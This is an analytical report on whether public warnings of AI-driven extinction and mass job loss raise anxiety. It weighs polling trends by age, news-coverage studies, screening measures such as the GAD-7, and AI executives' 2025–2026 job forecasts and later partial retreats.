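# Public anxiety about AI: how warnings of extinction and mass job loss affect mental health and opinion

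## The charge against AI warnings and the terms needed to test it

Public anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from mild unease about chatbots to fear of job loss or human extinction. Part of this anxiety comes from an unusual source. Some of the people who build AI systems, and some of the scientists whose research made those systems possible, say publicly that the technology may do enormous damage. An *extinction warning* is a public statement that AI could kill all or most people. A *mass-automation forecast* is a public prediction that AI will soon do most jobs, or most jobs of one large class, such as entry-level office work. Critics call such statements a "doom narrative".

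Many critics think the warnings are false. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that they draw attention away from present harms. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) treats them as a kind of advertising. Another objection is that frequent warnings of extinction and forecasts of mass automation frighten many people, and that this fear is itself a social harm, even if every warning is sincere. Evidence can help assess this last charge because it is about how the warnings affect their audience.

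### Who makes the charge

The editors of the scientific journal *Nature* made an early version of the charge in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (risks to the survival of humanity) "are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes this line in order to attack it. The editors' two stated complaints were political, although "fearmongering" suggests frightened readers. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

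The most persistent accuser since then is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's advanced AI. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative" that, Gizmodo reported, he thought unhelpful to people, industry, society and governments. He went on to describe harm to investment rather than distress. According to PC Gamer, he worried that relentless pessimism scares people out of investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. Nature's editors had complained of the opposite effect on investment. Huang also granted that the pessimists say many sensible things.

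By spring, the charge had extended to warnings' effects on young people. Around 1 May, Huang argued that job-loss warnings could discourage graduates from going into software engineering just when the United States needs more engineers, as Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*. A few days later Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that "a small proportion of high school students" are "kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. He offered no data, and Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, noted that no research maps how job warnings affect high school students. The Decoder reports that LeCun, while still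 at Meta, and François Chollet, another AI researcher, had warned that people who come to see catastrophe as inevitable may become depressed and anxious. It also reports LeCun's view that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it causes fear.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to large online audiences, wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2026), that the story of mass unemployment is "stoking unnecessary fear". An older letter of his in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, offers some evidence of harm. High school students taking courses from a company backed by Ng's investment fund said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction, and they wanted no part in that. Cal Newport, a computer science professor, accuses AI leaders of "doom trolling" in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

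Huang returned to the subject in September 2026, after a new round of extinction warnings. He told CBS that "scaring people is unnecessary" and called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). On Ezra Klein's podcast the same week, he called the predictions "hurtful" and denied that alarmists do any social good. His example, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), was that young people might skip college because they expect AI to eliminate their prospects.

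These critics allege different harms. Huang talks mostly about lost engineers, students and investment. A graduate who calmly decides against programming may have made a mistake without suffering any distress, so testing Huang's complaint would require enrolment figures and, some years later, wage data. LeCun and Chollet, by contrast, make a claim about mental health, though LeCun estimates that only a small proportion of one age group is affected.

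### The reply of those who warn

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave the standard reply to these complaints in May 2025, before most of them were made. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he forecast heavy losses of entry-level office jobs and said that producers of the technology "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought most workers did not know what was about to happen to them, and that a successful warning would itself leave them a little better off. He asked critics who say the companies are hyping their products to consider what happens if the warnings are right. He accepted that his position looked contradictory, since he had spent that day on stage promoting what his AI could do.

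Ng, one of the critics, does not doubt that many people who fear extinction are sincere. Huang said in May 2026 that those who warn about AI are trying to help, but by September he was saying that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial stake. Nvidia sells the chips, Anthropic sells the models, Ng's fund invests in AI companies, and LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a laboratory trying to overcome what he sees as the limits of current systems. A speaker's motives affect how far to trust them but have little bearing on whether their words frighten people.

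The philosopher Huw Price defends the warnings on more general grounds. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. If AI could kill eight billion, he argues, the tolerable risk must be far smaller than for a shuttle launch. He uses the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who would dismiss the warnings.

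An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 percent, but Scribner notes that he also calls such estimates a "wild guess". Huang takes this as a reason to stop making predictions. Price would answer that risk managers routinely work from rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a big enough disaster. He replies that this might be true when the probabilities are tiny, but those that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

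Simple arithmetic, which Price does not use, shows how public fear affects this argument. Let *H* be the harm a disaster would do, *r* the amount by which a warning lowers its probability, and *C* the harm the warning itself does, including any distress. The warning is worth giving when *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* includes the loss of all humanity, even a tiny *r* justifies a good deal of distress. But *r* must be more than zero, and a warning that leaves people feeling helpless, as LeCun says it does, might not lower the risk at all. The argument is also harder to apply to forecasts of mass automation, because *H* is large but finite and a mistaken forecast can itself deprive people of a career.

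Amodei's duty of honesty also leaves open how to word a warning and how often to repeat it, choices that a doctor who owes a patient the truth still has to make. The charge and the reply can both be correct, because how much the warnings harm people's health is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous.

### Four links

LeCun says that high school students have read the warnings, "take that seriously" and are "kind of depressed", and that the effect on their psychology is "profound". For this charge to be true, four causal links must hold.

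1. **People meet the warnings.** Evidence for this would be counts of news coverage or, better, surveys asking people what they have heard. A speech that fills technology podcasts for a week may never reach most of the public.
2. **They come to believe them.** Belief needs its own questions, such as how likely a person thinks extinction or mass job loss is, and how soon. Experiments can show whether a message shifts the answers.
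3. **They become distressed.** Someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and seldom think about it. Distress means fear, dread or worry that the person actually feels.
4. **Their health or daily life suffers.** This requires evidence of symptoms, lost sleep, missed work or school, or a need for treatment.

Fewer people are affected at each step from hearing a warning to being harmed by it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 people hear a warning, 40 of those 80 come to believe it, 10 of the believers feel real distress, and 1 of those 10 sleeps badly for weeks. A critic of the warnings could cite the 80 and a defender the 1, and both figures would be accurate.

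People can also become afraid of AI without hearing a public warning. A copywriter who is losing commissions can feel afraid without an executive's forecast, and her distress is not evidence against such forecasts. Therapists' reports are hard to interpret for this reason. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reports that Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, now regularly hears clients' fears about AI and says she has never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Her account is good evidence that some people in treatment feel such fear. But neither therapy clients nor Silicon Valley residents are typical of the country, and counting the clients who raise the subject would not show whether their fear came from a public warning, their employer or using the technology.

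### Concern, AI anxiety and clinical anxiety

Commentators often slide from "most people are worried about AI" to "AI is making people ill". Three terms help to keep the steps apart.

*Concern* is a poll answer saying that something worries the respondent. For example, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A person can choose "more concerned" as a considered judgement about policy, as they might about the national debt, without feeling anything in particular.

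*AI anxiety* is unease or fear about AI that a person reports, usually on a questionnaire such as the 21-item AI Anxiety Scale. A typical item asks how strongly the respondent agrees with a statement like "I am afraid that AI will replace someone's job". This comes closer to measuring feeling, but a high score means only that the respondent agrees strongly with fearful statements. They may still sleep and work well.

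*Clinical anxiety* is anxiety severe and lasting enough to impair daily life and meet diagnostic criteria. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires excessive worry about several matters on more days than not for at least six months. The worry must also be hard to control, come with symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and cause serious distress or impairment. Someone who worries only about AI would not obviously qualify, however intense the worry.

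Large surveys cannot give everyone a clinical interview, so researchers often use the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test that the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and colleagues published in 2006. One question asks how often, over the past two weeks, the respondent has been bothered by not being able to stop or control worrying. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 21. Mild anxiety starts at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15, and 10 is the usual cut-off for further evaluation.

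A score of 10 is not a diagnosis. In Spitzer's original study, that cut-off correctly identified 89 percent of patients with the disorder and 82 percent of those without it. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had the disorder, a test with those rates would flag about 45 of them, along with about 171 of the 950 who were well. Only about one in five of the people flagged would have the disorder. The GAD-7 also has no questions about AI, and a high score alone does not show what caused the anxiety. Nor does the test measure depression, the word LeCun used, for which researchers have other tests.

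### How to read a survey

A survey's accuracy depends partly on how its respondents are chosen. In a *probability sample*, the pollster selects people at random, for instance by picking home addresses from a postal list, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. This makes chance error easy to estimate. With 1,000 respondents, a simple random sample gives a result within about 3 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20, and halving that margin takes four times as many people. Many cheaper polls use panels that people choose to join, often online and for small payments. Pollsters can weight such a panel to match the population on age, sex and education. They cannot be sure it matches on traits they have not measured, such as an interest in technology or a tendency to worry, and a larger panel does not remove any resulting bias. Random samples have a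 weakness too, because many of the people selected refuse to answer.

Wording can change results just as much. Asking "How worried are you about AI?" brings AI to mind, while asking people to name the biggest problem in their lives leaves them to choose between AI and problems such as rent or illness. The second question measures *salience*, how high an issue ranks among those people name or choose as important. The same person can answer "very worried" to the first question and not mention AI in answer to the second. Time limits matter too, because extinction "ever" and extinction "within ten years" are different claims. Earlier questions also affect answers, so ten questions about killer robots will influence responses to the eleventh. The safest way to measure a trend is to compare answers to identical questions from samples drawn in the same way.

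It is harder to establish what causes what. If a study finds that people with more AI anxiety also score higher on the GAD-7, that correlation alone can't show why. Fear of AI may have damaged their health. People who are already anxious may also worry more about AI, as they do about most things. Or a third factor, such as insecure work, debt or loneliness, may cause both. The measures can also overlap, since one GAD-7 question is about feeling afraid that something awful might happen, and a person preoccupied with extinction could truthfully answer "nearly every day".

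Researchers have two main ways to separate them. They can follow the same people over time and check whether fear of AI rises before health declines, which helps establish which came first but doesn't rule out hidden third factors. Or they can run a *survey experiment*, in which they randomly assign respondents to read a warning or some other text and then compare their answers. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers comes from the text. But most such experiments record reactions to one message a few minutes after people read it, while the critics' complaint is about years of repetition.

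## American concern about AI since 2021, set against the volume of warnings

The Pew Research Center asked national samples of American adults the same basic question about AI six times between November 2021 and June 2026. Warnings about AI became common during those years, so Pew's results offer a rough check on whether public concern rose as well.

The question is about daily life and does not mention extinction or jobs. In the 2021 version, which Strategic Finance's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI* reproduces, Pew first explained that AI computer programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It then put its concerned-or-excited question about the increased use of these programs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series, in percent:

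| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern jumped once, by 14 points in about eight months, and has stayed within two points of its new level since. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld that the jump was "a notable shift in public opinion". Most of the increase came from the group with mixed feelings, whose share fell by ten points, while the share of enthusiasts fell by five. The 2026 chart describes the question without the words "computer programs", so the wording may have changed slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a jump this large.

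Chance can't account for the rise in concern since 2021 either. Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in 2021, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022), and 11,201 in 2023. Later samples were smaller, with 5,410 adults in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2025), 5,023 in June 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025) and 3,488 a year later (McClain and Park). All were probability samples from Pew's standing panel. The 2025 and 2026 samples are small enough that the rise from 50 to 52 percent between them could be due to chance.

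### The young and the middle-aged moved in opposite directions

The level national figure hides a good deal of movement. McClain and Park also break down the share who are more concerned than excited by age:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
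| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern jumped in every age group in 2023, slightly more among people over 50 than among the young. It then rose among adults under 30, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, but fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. These two changes roughly cancel out in the national figure. The under-30s went from being the least concerned group in 2023 to the second most concerned in 2026, behind people over 65.

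Age groups are smaller than the full sample, so changes from one year to the next are somewhat uncertain. A subgroup of 500 people would have a margin of error of at least four points. The rise among 18-to-29-year-olds is larger than that and continued over two successive surveys. New people entering the age group cannot explain the whole rise, because only a quarter of its birth years changed between 2023 and 2026. For turnover alone to produce a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

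### What happened between the two surveys of 2022 and 2023

Pew's December survey came within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, before most Americans had tried a chatbot. It also preceded two famous warnings. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge that this statement has attracted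 more public and media attention than any other attempt to communicate the risks of AI.

Pew began its next survey on 31 July, so the jump in concern fits the idea that warnings frightened people, but several other explanations fit equally well. In the same eight months, millions of people used a chatbot for the first time, teachers began to receive machine-written essays, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. People could have become more concerned by seeing what chatbots could do. Chatbots also caused some of the warnings, since the pause letter was a response to the rapid progress that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown. With one survey before these events and one after, nobody can separate their effects.

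Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* compares concern among people who had heard different amounts about AI. Among those who had heard "a lot", the share who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points, to 47 percent. Among those who had heard only "a little", it rose by 19 points, to 58 percent. This suggests that concern didn't come mostly from following news about AI, including the warnings, since people who had heard more would then probably be more worried. However, people who like technology probably hear more about AI, and their enthusiasm could mask an effect of the warnings.

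Many Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and more than a year before the best-known extinction warnings. NPR reported that concerned survey respondents that year gave reasons that included the loss of human jobs, surveillance and hacking, and a lack of human connection.

### How much warning reached the public

The ideal evidence would be a yearly survey asking Americans whether they had heard anyone say that AI could kill everybody. Researchers have mostly measured three proxies: what newspapers print, how much people say they have heard about AI in general, and what they search for online.

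The most recent content analyses find that news about AI is becoming darker. *The Many Morals of AI*, published in October 2026, compares the lessons readers would draw from AI stories in different parts of the world. It finds more cautionary tales in North American news than elsewhere, and links this to a broader negativity in North American journalism. The gloom in American readers' AI news may therefore partly reflect how most topics are covered.

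*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, a 25-fold increase, with an especially sharp climb after 2022. The count covers only one newspaper, which has a business readership, and it includes every kind of AI risk, so an article about a copyright lawsuit could count as much as one about human extinction.

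Coverage of AI has also become less optimistic, at least internationally. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, evaluated 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to communications departments. She classed 47 percent of the coverage as optimistic, down from 57 percent in 2025. Job losses made up 13 percent of the objections to AI in these articles, second to a broad category of ethical concerns at 32 percent. The top four storylines were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between nations. CARMA also tracked "AI as an existential threat", which ranked below these four.

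Extinction is also a small part of the coverage in academic counts. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that each reported at least one harm or possible harm from AI. Existential risks, which in this study include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 6.7 percent of the North American articles and 7.24 percent overall. Societal risks such as job losses, political manipulation and damage to journalism appeared in about half. The 16,312 articles came from a larger set of 42,853 about AI, most of which reported no harm, so existential risks appeared in fewer than 3 percent of the full set.

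These figures are approximate. A language model did the sorting, and the researchers kept only categories in which it caught at least 70 percent of the cases that human readers had marked, so extinction's true share could be somewhat higher. They also couldn't include articles behind paywalls. Even if extinction's share were doubled, it would still be far smaller than the shares for jobs and misinformation.

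Readers' choice of outlet affects how much they hear about extinction warnings. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 7,893 American articles on AI's negative effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In covering AI safety, outlets on the right focused on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while outlets on the left wrote more about unreliable systems with weak safeguards. Even so, Republicans were no more worried than Democrats by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned.

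Older studies show how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searched for language associated with danger and found it in 37.7 percent of articles before the release and 44.8 percent afterwards. The method is rather blunt, because it can count ordinary words such as "problem" or "safe" as signs of danger even in sentences unrelated to AI. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) used human coders and found that articles about short-term risks multiplied after the release, while those about long-term risks, including extinction, increased more modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

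Some researchers doubt that the news about AI is mainly negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that coverage is led by industry and generally positive. Part of its evidence is a 2018 study of British media, now very old for this subject, in which nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that monitors AI incidents in the news, provides more recent evidence. Incidents have received more attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. An American reading about AI in 2025 therefore probably saw more alarming stories than in 2021, and more cheerful ones too.

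Counts of news articles also exclude podcasts, YouTube and TikTok, where many young people might hear warnings about AI. Sanchis notes that podcasts are an increasingly important outlet for AI executives. Many people may therefore have heard the extinction argument even if only a small share of newspaper articles mention it.

Surveys measure more directly how much people hear about AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025. The share rose from about a third to 62 percent among adults under 30, but by only 13 points among those over 65. The question doesn't distinguish between hearing Hinton discuss extinction and hearing a friend praise a chatbot's recipes.

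Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the November 2023 international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after press stories about suicides involving chatbots. This suggests that news about AI can prompt people to search when it affects them strongly enough, and that extinction warnings had not done so on a large scale. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk.

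Searching is an imperfect sign of fear, however, because a frightened person might type "will AI kill us" or avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people tend to shut out reminders of death, which could make searches rare even among those upset by a warning. They also cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, though the pollster raised the subject. In the organisation's later test of campaign messages, extinction was the weakest theme.

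### Testing the charge against the timing

Journalists often assume that warnings about AI influence public concern. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), a report on Pew's latest results, says that alarming headlines and predictions of a jobs "bloodbath" are "clearly influencing the bad vibes". If more warnings simply produce more concern, the two should rise together.

From 2022 to 2023, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, and the share who were mainly concerned about it rose by 14. Over the next two years, the share who had heard a lot rose by another 14 points, but the mainly concerned share fell by 2. The Wall Street Journal also covered AI risk far more in 2025 than in 2022. The simple claim that more warnings produce more concern therefore does not hold for the country as a whole. The letter and the statement may have raised concern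 in 2023, but two more years of similar messages did not increase the share of Americans who were mainly concerned.

Warnings could still explain the trend in more complicated ways. Perhaps in 2023 they reached nearly everyone they could persuade, and later warnings only repeated what those people already believed. News usually has less effect the second time people hear it. Both the jump and the plateau would then be effects of warnings, and the plateau would even support the critics in one respect, since concern has never gone back down. But this explanation would fit almost any series that rises and then levels off, so it is hard to test with these data.

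Another possibility is that warnings raised concern while something else, most obviously experience with the technology, lowered it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, against 33 percent in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. People who find a chatbot useful for their email may stop thinking of it as sinister. This would fit the fall in concern among those aged 50 to 64, whose chatbot use rose from 25 to 42 percent. However, the young use chatbots the most, at 66 percent, and have become more worried.

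Adults under 30 provide the strongest evidence for the critics. They reported the largest increase in how much they had heard about AI, and their concern kept rising after other age groups' concern had levelled off. It rose from 39 percent in August 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. But the most famous warning aimed at young workers, Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, appeared only in late May 2025, about two weeks before Pew's survey, so at least that half of the increase was probably under way before it. The further eight-point rise by June 2026 coincided with a year of prominent job forecasts, but also with a hard job market for new graduates. Axios itself mentions that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff may have reduced hiring.

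Young adults also have complaints about AI that have little to do with executives' forecasts. In the June 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 61 percent of adults under 30 said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58 percent said that it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. About four in ten people over 65 held each of these views. Gottfried and colleagues found that 25 percent of young adults thought chatbots helped their own creativity and 20 percent thought they hurt it, while older groups were more favourable. Age made little difference on the question closest to the demand in the pause letter, with between 61 and 65 percent of every age group saying that AI is advancing too quickly.

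The reasons people give in their own words are consistent with this. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, Pew Research Center asked the 57 percent of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common answer, from 27 percent of them, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned misinformation, and 17 percent doubted that people could keep AI under control. Extinction fears would most naturally appear in this last group, which is about one in ten of all adults. Even there, the worry could be quite ordinary, as with one man who wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

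A warning might make someone generally uneasy about AI without coming to mind when a pollster asks for a reason, so these answers can't rule out that warnings have an influence. But they make it unlikely that most Americans who are concerned about AI are thinking of extinction.

### What a three-way answer can hide

The plateau would be weaker evidence against the simple charge if concerned Americans had become much more concerned since 2023, which Pew's question would not show. Someone with a vague dislike of chatbots and someone who lies awake thinking about extinction both answer "more concerned". Suppose feelings about AI were scored from 0, pure excitement, to 100, pure dread, and everyone above 55 gave that answer. If everyone who scored 60 in 2023 scored 90 today, the published figure would not change.

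The same weakness may have exaggerated the 2023 jump. In December 2022, 46 percent of respondents felt equally concerned and excited, and many of them may have been just below the cutoff for the concerned category. A small rise in their concern, say from 52 to 57 on the imaginary scale, would have moved them into that category and looked like a large change in public opinion.

Answers to other questions suggest that some opinions hardened while the main series did not change. The share of Americans who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose by 6 points between 2024 and 2025, to 61 percent, and from 2024 to 2026 a growing share expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These are firmer views about particular problems, but not necessarily stronger fear. To find out whether fear has grown, pollsters would need to ask the same people every year how worried they are about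 AI, how often they think about it and whether the worry keeps them from doing anything.

Pew's wording also limits the test, because it asks about AI "in daily life". Someone who enjoys using AI every day but believes a future system could kill everyone might well answer "equally both", so an extinction warning could change their beliefs without changing their answer. The latest poll predates the extinction warnings of September 2026, so only later polls can show their effect.

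### Why the Bentley-Gallup series took a different path

In a second series of polls, the polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing "more harm than good" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Over the same years, the share of Americans that Pew counted as concerned went from 52 percent to 50 percent and back to 52 percent.

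Both organisations recruit their panels by random sampling, so the difference may come from their questions rather than from a mistake by either one. Pew asks how people feel about AI's growing role in daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects on society. A person can feel uneasy about where AI is going and still think that, so far, it has done about as much good as harm. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52 percent of respondents chose the balanced answer, compared with 37 percent in Pew's survey.

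The two questions also divide the public at different points. On the imaginary scale, "more harm than good" might begin at 65, because fewer people choose it than choose "more concerned". If a tenth of the population moved from 67 to 62 between 2023 and 2025, Gallup would record a clear improvement and Pew would record no change. If they returned to 67 in 2026, Gallup would record a sharp deterioration and Pew would again record no change. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how both results could be accurate. Differences in interview dates or in the preceding questions could add to the gap. The Bentley-Gallup survey is largely about business, which may lead respondents to think of AI as something companies do to them.

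Gallup's results are even harder than Pew's to reconcile with the claim that warnings have steadily worsened public opinion of AI. Between 2023 and 2025, while coverage of AI risk was expanding, the public's view of AI became markedly less negative. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose over those two years, before slipping from 31 to 27 percent in 2026. A critic could reply that the main shock came in the spring of 2023, and that people then calmed down until the job forecasts of 2025 and 2026 alarmed them again. Gallup's comparison starts in 2023, so it has no reading from before the supposed shock.

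Gallup found the same pattern among young adults as Pew, with concern about AI dipping slightly in 2024 and then rising steeply for two years. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The 2025 rise came when national opinion was still much more favourable than in 2023. The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29 to 41 percent in the last year. Young Americans have almost certainly become more negative about AI, because two surveys with different questions and panels are unlikely to produce the same pattern by accident.

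## Forecasts of mass job loss by AI executives, 2025 to 2026

Young Americans turned against AI over the same two years in which several AI executives forecast that it would soon take over much office work. Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on 28 May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent "in the next one to five years". American unemployment was a little above 4 percent at the time, so even a rise to 10 percent would more than double it.

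Axios also reported that Amodei and others feared companies would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give existing workers' tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work on their own. If Amodei and the others are right, the earliest sign would be young people failing to find a first job, well before any large rise in layoffs.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" his company and others would have an AI that could write code like a mid-level engineer. He expected this to eventually reduce the need for human programmers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made mixed forecasts. *Tech Giant CEOs Retreat From AI Jobs Apocalypse Predictions Amid Revenue Push* reports that he once predicted AI would "replace most of the jobs people do today". Rogelberg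 (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, reports that in June 2025 Altman said many jobs would go away but that people had always found new things to do.

Some business leaders never accepted the forecast. Rogelberg writes that Jensen Huang thinks AI will leave the number of jobs unchanged. David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, has argued since at least late 2025 that the panic is overblown. He points out that American civilian employment has grown by 145 percent since 1962, through several waves of automation.

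Amodei responded to this kind of history in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it might leave a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so displaced workers could learn others. Amodei expects AI to keep improving at those other skills too. The dispute is therefore about whether the new tasks that appear will still need people, which employment figures since 1962 can't settle.

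### "Something Big Is Happening"

The deadlines became shorter in February 2026. Newport's *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within twelve to eighteen months, or by August 2027 at the latest. His forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and it could be right even if most professionals keep their jobs.

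The warning that reached the most people came from Matt Shumer, a much less famous executive who runs a small AI company. On 10 February he published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". It had 73 million views within two days by X's own count, which QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls "not-always-reliable". A view also doesn't mean that someone read the essay. Even so, few warnings about AI have probably spread so far so quickly.

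In the shortened version of *Something big is happening in AI* that Fortune printed, Shumer (2026) compares the moment to February 2020, when most people were ignoring Covid. He says AI now does the technical part of his job, and that people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields are about to have the same experience. He forecasts that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, with the effects on the economy taking longer. He thinks no job done on a computer is safe in the medium term.

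Much of the essay is advice. Shumer tells readers to build up savings, to be careful about new debt and to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI. He tells parents to rethink the usual plan of good grades, a good college and a stable profession, which he says leads to the jobs most exposed to AI. He writes that he doesn't want readers to feel helpless. *Something big is happening in AI, but …* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) calls the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible.

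Shumer also changed Amodei's forecast when he repeated it. Amodei had said AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted it *will*. Rogelberg later dropped "entry-level", writing that Amodei had once claimed AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Both versions are more frightening than the original. Many people encountered the forecasts second-hand, in a stronger form than the speaker had chosen, which complicates blaming the forecasts for public fear.

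### A partial retreat

By late May 2026 the first year of Amodei's window had passed, and Altman told a banking conference in Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted" that it had not. He still defended having raised the risk, which he said might still materialise. He changed his mind partly because he had tried handing his messages and email to an AI and then gone back to answering them himself, which is weak evidence about the labour market.

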